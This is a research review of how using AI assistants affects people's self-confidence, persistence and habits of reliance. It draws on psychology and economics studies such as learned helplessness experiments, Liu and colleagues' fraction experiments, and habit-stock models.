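The last event is the better test, because everyone planned it alone after two rounds with or without help. The two groups were equally confident before starting it. But the group with help had received only two pieces of advice, and people may not learn much about whether they can plan a dinner party from planning a recruitment event. The result doesn't rule out a loss of confidence over hundreds of tasks.

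In the first experiment, people who chose to turn down the advice became more confident in themselves after finishing the plan, which is one hint in favour of mastery experience. They may have learned that they could manage alone, or they may have wanted to feel that they had chosen well. In the second experiment, people who were not offered advice showed no comparable gain. Completing a task alone may therefore not be enough to raise confidence, and it may matter that the person turned down help.

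In experiments on jokes, stories, poetry and visual art, Taly Reich found that seeing AI-made work raised people's confidence in their own creative ability and could make them more willing to try creative work themselves. Their confidence rose because they thought of AI as a poor artist and compared themselves favorably with it. The effect was smaller for factual work, where they thought AI was as good as they were or better. It should shrink for poetry too if people come to think of AI as a good poet. These participants were comparing themselves with AI rather than relying on it, so the finding is only indirect evidence about how reliance affects confidence.

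### Confidence with help and without it

Some of the disagreement may come from using "confidence" to describe two different beliefs. A person can be confident that their work will turn out well with AI's help, and much less confident that they could do it alone. If using AI increased the first kind of confidence and reduced the second, the findings from the surveys and the experiments could both be correct.

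There is reasonable evidence for a rise in the first belief. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people using ChatGPT scored higher on logic problems than people working alone, but greatly overestimated how well they had done.

*Generative AI in creative education* separates the two beliefs more directly. Art students who used AI were more confident in the quality of the finished piece (a standardised coefficient of 0.36) and more likely to see it as something they would display. Their confidence in their own creativity was not consistently linked to AI use. The more of a piece the AI had generated, the more highly students thought of it, while outside assessors saw less of the student in it. Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so these are only associations, but they fit the idea that students can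 become prouder of their work without changing how they view their own ability.

The other half of the explanation, that confidence in unaided work falls, has much less support. Du and Yu came closest to asking people about this confidence, but could not tell whether reliance lowered it. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence before the final unaided event did not depend on whether they had received advice. The distinction helps explain why confidence rose in experiments and diaries, but it does not support the claim that relying on AI generally erodes people's confidence in what they can do alone.

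Li and colleagues asked students how capable they felt at design work, which now often involves AI. A student who answers "very capable" may be rating how well she works with AI's help. In future studies, researchers should ask how well people expect to do with AI, how well they expect to do without it, and which of the two they have in mind when they decide to delegate.

### More reliance without less confidence

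If Lee and Moray were right about the comparison, a reliance loop can occur without any fall in self-confidence. Suppose someone rates her own chance of success at 65 out of 100 and the AI's at 60, so she does the task herself. A few months later, she rates herself at 70 and the AI at 75. She is more confident than before, but now prefers to delegate.

Real people are less mechanical than this, and Biswas and colleagues' estimates show by roughly how much. In their data, with both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1,

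change in the log-odds of delegating = 1.92 × change in belief in the AI − 1.54 × change in self-confidence.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of delegating to the chance of not delegating. The table applies these weights to an invented person who starts with both ratings at 60 out of 100 and delegates half of her tasks.

| What changes | Belief in AI | Self-confidence | Share delegated |
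|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Self-confidence falls | 60 | 50 | 54% |
| Both rise, belief in AI faster | 75 | 65 | 55% |
| Both rise, self-confidence faster | 65 | 75 | 47% |

She delegates about the same amount whether her self-confidence falls by ten points or rises by five, because in the second case her trust in the AI also rises by fifteen. Someone looking only at how much she delegates could not tell which had happened. The difference matters because growing trust may just be ordinary learning about the tool. The weights come from short questions with no lasting stakes, so the percentages are only illustrations.

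In Colombatto and colleagues' randomized experiment, advice raised trust in the AI but did not change average self-confidence. This gives some reason to think that reliance can grow through trust in the AI, without a loss of self-confidence. Biswas and colleagues show how such trust might spread from one task to another. Their participants did three kinds of task, in varying order, with what they believed was the same AI. The researchers set its accuracy at 30% for spotting grammatical errors, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. People whose belief in the AI was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief about three to four points higher, before they had seen the AI attempt it.

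People's expectations of the AI depended on what they believed about it after the previous task. Once the researchers accounted for those beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy made no further difference. People also adjusted their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted, so a mistaken first impression could last for some time.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover of belief as irrational, which seems too strict. If a chatbot is excellent at describing photographs, that is some evidence that a competent company built it, and a reasonable person might expect more of its travel plans. But its abilities may be very uneven. In this experiment, someone who went from pictures to grammar brought their raised expectations to the task that the AI got wrong 70% of the time.

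On the estimates above, a fifteen-point rise in belief during one task would become a rise of only about 4.5 points at the start of the next, enough to move our invented person from delegating 50% of tasks to about 52%. Colombatto and colleagues also found no clear carryover of trust to their final event. Their participants had received advice only twice and nobody told them how good it was, whereas Biswas and colleagues showed people after every question whether the AI had been right.

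### Cognitive surrender

Everything so far assumes that people compare the AI with themselves, at least roughly, but researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania have proposed that often they don't. According to PsyPost's *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, *cognitive surrender* means adopting an AI's judgment as one's own without examining it. Psychologists commonly describe two systems of reasoning, quick instinct and slow deliberation, and the theory behind the term adds AI as a third, external one.

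In the supporting experiments, people solved puzzles with access to a chatbot that sometimes confidently gave wrong answers. Many participants submitted those answers, and a large share still did when the researchers paid bonuses for correct ones, which makes it less likely that they simply didn't care about being right.

But accepting a wrong answer does not by itself show that someone made no comparison. A person who knows she is bad at puzzles and thinks the chatbot is nearly always right could carefully compare her ability with the chatbot's and still accept its answer. Her mistake would be trusting it too much, which Lee and Moray's account already allows for. To show surrender, researchers would need to find people who knew they had good reason to trust their own answer but took the AI's anyway.

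Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed important steps from the AI's advice. In their second experiment, people who received the advice included 17.9% of the missing steps in their plans, compared with 24.7% for people without it, even though the most complete plan earned a $10 bonus. Confident people included more of the missing steps overall, but there was no sign that confidence protected them from the effect of the advice. The advice seems to have made confident and unconfident people about equally likely to overlook what it left out.

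That is what we would expect if people stop asking whether they could do better once they see an answer. But the advice also made the plans more complete overall, which weakens this evidence, because a participant might reasonably have thought that a long, tidy list needed no additions. Still, if surrender is common, people could come to rely on AI more while their opinion of themselves stayed high, because they had stopped making the attempts that would have tested it.

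## Does constant help teach people to stop trying?

A person can be confident in her ability and still stop using it. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may reach for her phone whenever a restaurant bill arrives and, if the battery is dead, give up on working it out herself after a few seconds. The best-known psychological account of giving up is *learned helplessness*, passivity that follows experience of outcomes one cannot control. The idea comes from experiments on dogs in the 1960s.

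### Shocks that dogs could and could not stop

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), Seligman and Maier compared three groups of eight dogs. Each dog in the first group lay strapped in a hammock and received 64 electric shocks, and it could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head. The second group received shocks of the same average length, but their panels did nothing, and most of these dogs stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

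The next day, the researchers put every dog in a box with an electrified floor, where it could escape a shock by jumping over a shoulder-high barrier. Each dog had ten tries.

| Experience on the first day | Average failures to escape | Dogs that failed at least nine times |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks they could end | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Shocks they could not end | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

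The first two groups received much the same shocks, so the shocks alone can't explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that dogs in the second group had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks, and so had no reason to try. In another experiment, dogs that had already learned to jump the barrier pressed the useless panels more than untrained dogs did, and later escaped normally.

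People showed a similar pattern. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) gave students either problems with no solution or a loud noise they could not turn off. Afterwards, either experience made the students worse at escaping noise and at solving anagrams.

In all these experiments the subjects' efforts failed, whereas someone who asks a good chatbot for help succeeds. The 1967 paper ends with a closer parallel. It predicted that an animal that had received rewards regardless of what it did would be slower to learn to work for them.

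Maier and Seligman have since reversed their theory. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), they argue that passivity is the default response to prolonged bad events, and that animals learn control rather than helplessness. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews the evidence, most of it from rats. Shocks that a rat can't stop strongly activate serotonin-producing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, part of the brainstem, and this makes the rat passive later. Activating the same cells with a drug, without any shock, has the same effect. If the rat can end the shocks by turning a wheel, its prefrontal cortex detects this and reduces the brainstem response. Learning control also changes how the prefrontal cortex responds to later shocks, which would explain why the dogs that had first learned to jump the barrier were protected.

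The revision makes the comparison with AI weaker. Under the old theory, one could argue that AI users learn that their own effort makes no difference. Under the new theory, the passivity comes from a long and unpleasant experience, and asking a chatbot to add fractions is neither long nor unpleasant. The protective effect of control, which is close to Bandura's idea of mastery experience, might still apply to AI. If it does, AI should do less damage to adults who learned a skill before they had AI than to children who never practised it alone. We can't determine from the animal research whether that is true.

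### Help that makes people dependent

Research on people who received help or took a subordinate role offers closer precedents. In *Self-induced dependence* (1978), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Ann Benevento had people do a task alone, which they did well. For a different task, they then gave some people the title of "assistant" and others the title of "boss". When everyone returned to the first task, the assistants did only about half as well as before, though they had lost no skill. Langer and Benevento attributed this to people wrongly inferring from a lowly role that they are less competent.

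It's unclear whether a chatbot user is the boss or the assistant. She gives the instructions, but if she spends an afternoon pasting in questions and copying out answers, she may feel more like the assistant.

Langer later tested the effect of help itself in a trial with the physician Jerry Avorn, published in 1982. Nursing-home residents practised a simple jigsaw puzzle over several sessions. Those whom a helper had actively assisted did worse at the puzzle afterwards than those whom the helper had only encouraged.

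To study how dependence develops in everyday care, the psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues watched nursing-home residents wash, dress and eat, and recorded how staff responded to each thing a resident did. When residents let staff do things for them, they usually got the help and some company, but when they managed by themselves, staff mostly did not respond. Lonely residents therefore had a good reason to let staff do things for them.

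Baltes contrasted this "learned dependency" with learned helplessness because her residents had a kind of control, since acting dependent reliably brought people to them. Her observations alone can't show that the attention caused the dependence, because frail residents need more help and get more of it. But when Baltes, Eva-Maria Neumann and Susanne Zank later trained staff to support residents' independence, residents did more for themselves, as her account predicts.

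Learned dependency is a better model of AI use than learned helplessness. A chatbot user gets a finished answer by asking and no extra reward for managing alone. But the residents Baltes studied were rewarded with human company, which was scarce, whereas people who ask a chatbot to add fractions presumably want the answer. Those who want a response can get one just as easily by showing the chatbot their own work.

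### Taking the AI away

The most direct evidence about AI and giving up comes from three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, reported by Grace Liu and her colleagues in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes. One group worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while another worked alone. The researchers had given GPT-5 each fraction problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer at once. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on correct answers.

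| Final three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in Experiment 1, whose results look dramatic. To exclude people who could not do fractions, they dropped participants who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but such people could pass in the AI group by copying answers. Along with exclusions for failing an attention check, this removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only six of the 191 who had AI.

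If the AI group started with the same proportion of people who would have been excluded had they worked alone, then by a rough calculation about 44 of them were still in it at the end, nearly a quarter of the group. If those people skipped about half of the final problems and solved almost none, as people who can't do fractions might well do, both gaps in Experiment 1 would appear even if using AI had no effect on anyone.

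Experiment 2 fixed the problem by testing everyone on three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared and excluding people based on that test. It was also larger, with 585 people in the analysis. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six but remained statistically significant. The gap in skipping shrank from nine points to three and was no longer significant (P = 0.239). The data are compatible with anything from slightly less skipping after AI to about six points more.

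Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger than average for people who asked the AI for answers. These people skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for those who mainly asked for hints and 7% for those who had worked alone. But people who used the AI differently may have been different to begin with. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that had no AI. Both groups had worked alone, so the AI is very unlikely to have caused that gap. The non-users were probably better at fractions or more determined, in ways that three easy questions did not detect. If so, the people who asked for answers may have been less able or less determined from the start, and their extra skipping may have little to do with the AI.

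Experiment 3 provides the best evidence that AI reduces persistence. It used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college-entrance test, and found a significant difference in skipping between the randomly assigned groups (P = 0.008). But there were few skips in either group, about 20 among the 85 people in the AI group and two or three among the 83 who worked alone. Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, which is reasonable because nobody could have read the texts that fast. When they excluded the two lowest scorers in the AI group, its skip rate fell from 8% to 6%, but the difference between the groups was still significant.

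Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that a short session with an AI that gives answers makes people do worse on the next few problems they try without it. The evidence that they also give up sooner is weaker. It comes mainly from one small experiment, though the results of a larger one point the same way.

### Are AI users helpless?

Baratta and colleagues define control precisely enough to check whether "helplessness" is the right word. An individual controls an outcome if some action makes that outcome more or less likely than it would be without the action. The dogs with useless panels had no control, because nothing they did made any difference.

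Suppose a participant in one of Liu's experiments has a 75% chance of getting a fraction problem right by working it out and a 99% chance if she asks the AI by typing "answer?". While she has the AI, her own arithmetic matters little, because she can get the answer without doing any. But she still has excellent control over whether she gets the right answer, so on this definition she isn't helpless. Nor is she helpless after the researchers remove the AI, because her arithmetic then matters as much as it ever did.

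One could object that perceived control is what matters. The review *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* describes helplessness as a perceived lack of control, even when control might still be possible. A person might feel capable with a chatbot and helpless without one, even if they could manage well on their own.

Liu and colleagues did not ask participants how much control they felt they had, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. They ran four online experiments in which more than 3,500 people did work tasks such as writing emails and coming up with ideas. Some people used AI for one task and then did a different one alone. AI improved the first piece of work, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. When people went from AI to working alone, their intrinsic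 motivation (their interest in the work for its own sake) fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%, but their sense of control increased.

If these people had learned that their efforts were useless, they should have felt less in control when working alone. They seem to have been bored rather than helpless. Harder tasks might give a different result, since most people know they can write an email, but someone facing a three-step fraction problem alone may feel quite out of control.

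A survey, *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, found that people who offloaded their thinking to AI in a "dependent" way tended to report less intrinsic motivation. The association was stronger among 73 early-career workers (−0.47) than among 516 university students (−0.18). But the low motivation may have come first, because people who find their work dull have an obvious reason to hand it to AI. The survey therefore adds little to the evidence from the experiments.

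Researchers could test for helplessness by borrowing the design that Seligman and Maier used on the dogs. One group would get answers from an AI whenever they asked. Each person in a second group would get answers whenever a partner in the first group did, regardless of what they did themselves. A third group would work alone. If people in the second group later gave up more than their partners, the loss of control would be part of the cause. If both AI groups gave up equally often, researchers could drop helplessness as the explanation and look for another.

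### Other reasons to give up

The most ordinary explanation is lack of practice. Participants who worked alone did 11 or 12 fraction problems before the final three, and saw the correct solution whenever they got one wrong. Many in the AI group did far less arithmetic. Everyone had already seen the first of the final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, earlier in the session. People who are out of practice will make more mistakes, and they may also skip more problems because the problems are harder for them. In both fraction experiments, about half of the gap in problems solved came from wrong answers rather than skips, which fits this explanation well.

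Practice explains the reading experiment less well. Answering a question about asteroids doesn't teach anyone much about bus lanes, although the questions did share a format that people could get used to. Practice explains Wu's results even less well, because the second task was different from the first.

Liu and colleagues prefer an explanation based on expectations. If a chatbot answers in seconds, people may come to expect problems to take seconds, and a minute of ordinary arithmetic may then feel tedious. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants how long they expected the problems to take or how hard the problems felt. Yu's experiments also suggest that people can badly misjudge AI's speed, so the effect may depend on how fast the AI seems.

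People may also get used to putting in little effort, however long the work takes. Eisenberger (1979) found evidence that the amount of work people have to do for one reward affects how hard they later work for another. In one experiment, 12 depressed psychiatric patients sorted items for a psychologist's approval. They worked longer and got more done if a ward attendant had earlier made them complete several jobs for each bit of approval. Getting 12 right answers by typing one word 12 times could have the opposite effect. Researchers could separate effort from speed by using an AI that takes a full minute to answer. If people still gave up sooner afterwards, the cause would have to be the lack of effort, not the speed.

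Participants may also have been annoyed at losing ChatGPT. The instructions had said that it would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. In Experiment 2, people who worked alone also lost a sidebar before the final problems, which was a sensible precaution. But the sidebar contained only worked examples they had already seen, so losing it was a much smaller loss than losing a tool that could answer every problem. Annoyance should pass quickly, so it would be useful to test people again the next day. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, and say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days.

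Skipping was also a reasonable choice in these experiments, because participants received the same pay whether they struggled with a problem or moved on. After watching an AI solve 11 fraction problems, a participant may conclude that nobody needs her to solve the twelfth. Paying for correct answers would show whether she had become less willing to try in general or only when trying earned her nothing extra.

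These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different consequences for a reliance loop. Annoyance would disappear within minutes. A changed expectation of speed might wear off after some work without AI, but someone who uses AI every day would not go without it long enough for that to happen. Lack of practice could build up for years, and the result would be a loss of skill rather than willingness.

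### From giving up to asking again

None of these experiments offered people the AI again after they had worked without it. Liu and colleagues call the change in expectations "self-reinforcing" because handing over one task makes working alone feel harder, which makes handing over the next more attractive. Their experiments test only part of the first effect, and the second is an inference.

It is reasonable to infer that people who give up on a problem will turn to AI, but they could also ask a colleague, do the job badly or leave it undone. In these experiments, they could easily leave a problem undone by pressing a skip button. Most jobs don't have one, so at work a person who would rather not try is more likely to ask the AI.

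The results allow a rough estimate of this path's strength. Suppose that everyone in the AI group used AI for all the earlier problems, and that they would have given the AI every extra problem they skipped if it had still been available. AI use on the earlier problems would then have raised later use by three to nine percentage points, depending on the experiment, a feedback strength of 0.03 to 0.09. This is lower than the 0.17 from Yu's carryover experiment. The estimate could be too high, because some people who skip a problem don't care about the answer and wouldn't have asked the AI for it. It could also be too low, because people who struggled through the final problems might have asked the AI if they could.

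A better experiment would bring both groups back at least a day later and let them try each problem, skip it or ask the AI. It should also measure how long people keep trying on problems where no AI is available. If the people who gave up sooner because of earlier AI use also asked the AI sooner, that would be good evidence for the second link. If they mostly skipped problems instead, constant help would have made them less persistent without making them more reliant on AI.

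## How do convenience and habit raise the wish for more help?

People who have kept their confidence and persistence may still ask AI for more help because asking is convenient. Suppose a receptionist, a lawyer and a translator all use a chatbot more than they did two years ago. The receptionist opens it whenever a complaint arrives by email, before thinking about what to write. The lawyer used to summarise cases himself but now finds the prospect tedious. The translator has agreed to deliver twice as many pages a week, which she can't do alone, however much she enjoys translating.

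The receptionist has an *automatic habit*, in which a cue triggers AI use without a decision. The lawyer has a *shifted reference point*. He has got used to the chatbot's speed, so the same work feels worse than before, which is similar to Liu's explanation of why people gave up. The translator has reorganised her work so that it depends on AI. Only the lawyer's wish for help has clearly grown. The receptionist may not particularly want help, and the translator needs it whether or not she wants it.

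Different changes would reduce each person's use of AI. A new email program might disrupt the receptionist's routine, and a smaller contract would let the translator rely on it less, but neither would make the lawyer's summaries less dull. The best evidence for his case is that people in Wu's experiments reported boredom when they went from using AI to working alone, but they had used it for only minutes.

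### Habits that a cue sets off

Psychologists use "habit" to mean something narrower than frequent behavior. According to *Psychology of Habit* (Wood and Rünger, 2016), a familiar context brings a habitual response to mind, and people can then carry it out without deciding to. They also tend to keep doing it for a while after the results get worse. In one study Wood and Rünger describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there than people with a weak habit, even when it was stale and they disliked it. People with the same strong habit ate little of the stale popcorn when they watched music videos in a campus meeting room.

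Researchers could test for an AI habit in the same way. They could make a chatbot worse at some task and see whether heavy users still turn to it at their own desks but not in an unfamiliar room with an unfamiliar screen. If people kept using it in both places, lost skill or confidence would be a better explanation than habit.

Habit more easily explains why someone opens a chatbot than what they do next, since writing a prompt usually takes some thought. It also fits less well when the problem is unfamiliar. James Bedford's first instinct was to ask ChatGPT about an AirPod lodged in a train seat, a problem he had presumably not faced regularly. Perhaps the cue was feeling stuck, which would make the habit much broader than eating popcorn at the cinema, because people get stuck on almost every kind of task.

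Habits in this sense usually take time to form. Wood and Rünger describe them as strengthening a little with each repetition, and people repeat many of their everyday actions. When people recorded once an hour what they were doing, about 43% of the actions were ones they performed almost daily, usually in the same context. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits such as flossing and stretching. Two reported the median time to form a habit, 59 days in one and 66 in the other, but individuals took from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit. Most of the 20 studies had a high risk of bias, so these figures are rough.

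At that pace, habit is a poor explanation for the carryover that Yu and colleagues found after two short tasks. It is a more plausible explanation for the growing use of AI drafts at Alibaba, where agents saw the same kind of screen in chat after chat for four weeks. Habits may not always form that slowly, though. Research in mice at Johns Hopkins University, described by SciTechDaily, suggests that the brain sometimes switches to automatic behaviour suddenly.

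A habit can make people use something more without making them want it more, as the stale popcorn shows. But the wish may follow, because people who do something often tend to infer that they meant to do it. The receptionist might notice that she always asks the chatbot about complaints and conclude that she prefers its replies to her own. If so, a survey of how much people want to use AI will partly measure how often they already use it.

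### The habit stock

Economists use "habit" more loosely, to mean any effect of past use on the value of using something again. The standard model comes from *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988). Past use builds up a *habit stock*, called "consumption capital" in the paper, which decays without further use. The larger the stock, the more a person gains from using the thing again. For AI, the stock could stand for the receptionist's routine, the lawyer's impatience or the translator's contracts, since the model does not distinguish between them.

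Suppose that a woman normally uses AI for ten hours a month, and that

next month's stock = half of (this month's stock + this month's use)

this month's use = 6 hours + 0.4 × this month's stock.

With a stock of 10, she uses AI for 6 + 4 = 10 hours, and the stock stays at 10. Now suppose a deadline raises her use to 20 hours in January.

| | Stock | Hours of use | Hours above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
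| January | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| February | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| March | 13.5 | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| April | 12.5 | 11 | 1 |

January's ten extra hours lead to two extra hours in February, so the feedback strength is 0.2. If only the previous month mattered, as in the weekly example at the start of this report, the excess in March would be 0.4 hours. It is 1.4 hours because the stock still holds part of January's use as well as February's. The stock also increases the effect of lasting influences. An improvement in the tool that directly adds one hour a month eventually adds about 1.7 hours, compared with 1.25 if only the previous month mattered. An experiment that measures only the next period, as Yu's did, can therefore be accurate for that period and still understate the loop.

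If the stock of past use has a stronger effect on current use, there may be a tipping point. Someone who starts slightly above it uses more and more, while someone who starts slightly below it gradually stops. Becker and Murphy point out that a temporary shock can then have permanent effects, as with soldiers who started taking drugs under the stress of the Vietnam War. Most stopped after coming home, but some did not. Becker and Murphy also expect strongly addictive goods to have many abstainers and many heavy users, with few people in between. The same split in AI use would be weak evidence of a tipping point, because AI can do much more in some jobs than in others.

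### People who see the habit coming

Becker and Murphy claim that addictions, even strong ones, are usually rational, meaning that people foresee how using something today will change what they want tomorrow and take this into account. They call a person potentially addicted to something if using more of it now leads the person to use more of it later. This definition covers jogging, religion and music as well as heroin, and it would cover any reliance loop. An addiction is harmful if past use lowers a person's later well-being or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them.

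Suppose a man has to write one report in January and another in February, and we score how well off each choice leaves him that month.

| | With AI | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 7 |
| February, if he worked alone in January | 10 | 7 |
| February, if he used AI in January | 8 | 2 |

Using AI in January leaves him worse off in February whether or not he uses it again, but it also widens AI's advantage over working alone from three points to six. Even if he foresees this, he will use AI in both months, because that gives him a total of 18 points and the most he can get by working alone in January is 17. This is a rational addiction, because he enters the loop knowingly and, on these numbers, it is the better choice.

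A man who thinks only about the current month would also use AI both times, so we can't tell from their behaviour which of them looked ahead. But suppose their employer announces in January that it will withdraw the AI in February. The man who looks ahead now works alone in January and totals 14, while the other uses AI until the last day and totals 12. Becker and Murphy propose a similar test using prices. If people foresee their own habits, they should cut down as soon as they learn that the price will rise.

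Foresight can also keep someone out of a loop. If using AI in January reduced the value of using it in February to 6 instead of 8, the man who looks ahead would work alone in January even without an announcement, because 17 is better than 16. The man who doesn't look ahead would again use AI both times.

Smokers seem to look ahead to some extent. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi showed that earlier evidence for Becker and Murphy's prediction was fragile, but they also found that smoking fell after American states passed cigarette tax increases and before those increases took effect. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Chaloupka (1990) found that younger and less educated people behaved more short-sightedly.

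### Paying people to put down their phones

A person can foresee a habit forming and still fail to resist it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) examined both foresight and self-control in an experiment on phones and social media, not AI assistants. They analyzed the time 1,933 American adults with Android phones spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers in the spring and summer of 2020.

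The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. During those weeks, these people used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the others, a reduction of 39%. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that.

We would expect this if abstaining had reduced the stock of habit built up by past use. The feedback strength from one three-week period to the next is 19/56, or 0.34. Allcott and colleagues' estimates of how fast the stock decays imply that habit roughly doubles the eventual effect of any lasting influence on use. They acknowledge that the stock is a simplification. People may also have learned that they could do without the apps, or lost touch with online friends who would have drawn them back.

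The researchers had told people about the payments three weeks in advance, which let them run Becker and Murphy's test. Participants predicted quite accurately that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. Yet they barely cut down beforehand, though this would have made the paid weeks easier. Their response was only about 12% of what the model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account. If AI users are similar, asking them whether they expect to become more reliant won't reveal whether they took that into account when they chose to delegate.

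Allcott and colleagues also gave a random 60% of participants a way to set daily time limits on their own apps. Nobody paid them to use it, but in the final weeks 78% still had limits low enough to have restricted their original use on at least some days. This option reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Economists treat such limits as a sign of a self-control problem because people who restrict their own future choices presumably expect to choose badly.

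From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spent on these apps, or 48 of 153 minutes a day. About half of the 48 minutes comes from the effect of the limits when they were new, and the rest is the extra habit that their model predicts temptation will build up over time. If temptation does build habit this way, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits faded, but it shrank slightly. They suggest that people's motivation to keep to the limits may have weakened. They also tried many other assumptions, and most gave a higher figure, so 31% may well be too low.

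We would learn little about AI even from a precise figure for social media, because someone who gives up a chatbot still has a report to write, while spending less time on Facebook leaves no such work to take over. The method would be much more useful for studying AI. An employer could pay a random group of staff to work without AI for three weeks, then measure how much they used it after the payments stopped.

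### Does every use add to the pull?

In the habit-stock model, every use of AI adds to the wish to use it again, and recent uses matter more than old ones. But perhaps only the first use matters, because someone trying a chatbot for the first time may learn that it is easy to use, and later uses can't teach her that again.

In *Incentives and Habit Formation in Health Screenings*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2024) tested these possibilities with 4,799 employees of the University of Illinois. They invited one group to a health screening every autumn for three years, and another group for only the last two of those years. Each year they drew lots again to decide who would be paid between $75 and $200 for attending.

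In the first group, the offer of money raised attendance at the first screening by 12.4 percentage points, from 49.4% to 61.8%. A year later, people who had received that offer were still 4.5 points more likely to attend, although the new draw was independent of the first. If the money affected the second year only by getting people to the first screening, then about 36 in every 100 people it brought in (4.5/12.4) came back when they otherwise would not have. The other estimates were 33 in 100 after two years and, in the second group, 32 in 100 after one year.

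A second screening added an estimated 6.3 points, which Jones and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. In a model with a decaying stock, the second screening should have affected the third year more than the first did, because it was more recent. They conclude that a single screening was enough, perhaps because people learned how the appointments worked or found they did not mind going.

This conclusion needs some caution because Jones and colleagues could compare first and second screenings in only one group, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The second year's money probably also brought in some people who had skipped the first year. If a first visit brings people back, these people should have returned too, and it is slightly odd that there is no clear sign that they did. An annual appointment is also hardly a habit as psychologists use the word. Wood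 and Rünger cite a review of 64 studies in which people's intentions predicted occasional acts, such as getting a flu shot, better than regular ones, such as wearing a seat belt.

If AI use worked like the screenings, most of the increased wish to use AI would come from trying it once. A free trial could then have a large and lasting effect, but going from weekly to daily use would not make anyone want AI more. The feedback strength would be close to zero after the first use, so no escalating loop would follow. A month without AI would also do little to reduce that wish, because people would still know what they had learned.

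People can keep discovering new uses for AI. Someone may learn in March that a chatbot can plan meals, in May that it can fix a spreadsheet, and in August that it can write to her landlord. If each discovery permanently raised her use for that kind of task, her total use would climb for months, just as it would if every use strengthened a habit. The climb would end when she ran out of new kinds of task, but AI systems can do more kinds as they become more capable.

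The social media experiment fits a decaying stock of habit better. Its participants had little left to discover about Facebook, and the effect of the payments faded over six weeks, whereas the effect of the first screening was almost unchanged after two years. Chatbot users may resemble the people at the screenings at first and the Facebook users later. Yu's carryover result is weak evidence that later use matters too, since many of the participants had presumably used a chatbot before.

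To find out, a company could copy the Illinois design by drawing lots in each of two months to decide which staff can use an AI tool that is new to them, then giving everyone access in the third. If habit works as a stock, access in the second month should affect third-month use more than access in the first. If only first use counts, staff who used the tool in either month should use it about equally in the third. Ordinary usage records can't replace the lottery. *How Do Habits Form?* (2024), a later version of the paper by Jones and colleagues, reports that estimates made without the random payments pointed to the opposite conclusion.

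### The pull of AI that nobody uses

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI can change what people do even if they never use it. For example, a lawyer who has never used a chatbot may find it harder to make himself write a long summary once he knows that a chatbot wrote a colleague's in a minute. The paper is purely theoretical and presents no data.

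A junior researcher in the model repeatedly chooses between a short project that pays off now and a long one that pays off more later. He can do either project himself or give it to an AI. The AI is more likely to succeed than he is while he is unskilled, but less likely than he would be with skill. Working alone allows him to become skilled, while using the AI keeps him unskilled. He also finds it hard to pass up an immediate reward, at a cost of

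α × (best immediate payoff available − immediate payoff of what he does)²,

where α is larger for people with less self-control. AI increases the best immediate payoff available, so working alone takes more self-control even if he leaves the AI untouched. This resembles the lawyer's shifted reference point, but here the reference point shifts as soon as the AI arrives, without any past use.

Fudenberg and Levine identify four effects that AI can have on an unskilled researcher.

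| Effect | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Blowing off | Does the long project himself | Gives the long project to the AI and stays unskilled |
| Discouragement | Does the long project himself | Gives a short project to the AI and stays unskilled |
| Reversal | Does the long project himself | Does a short project himself |
| Encouragement | Does the long project himself but stays unskilled | Works alone and becomes skilled |

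Blowing off and discouragement occur among people who care little about the future, while reversal and encouragement occur among patient people, who avoid the AI to become skilled.

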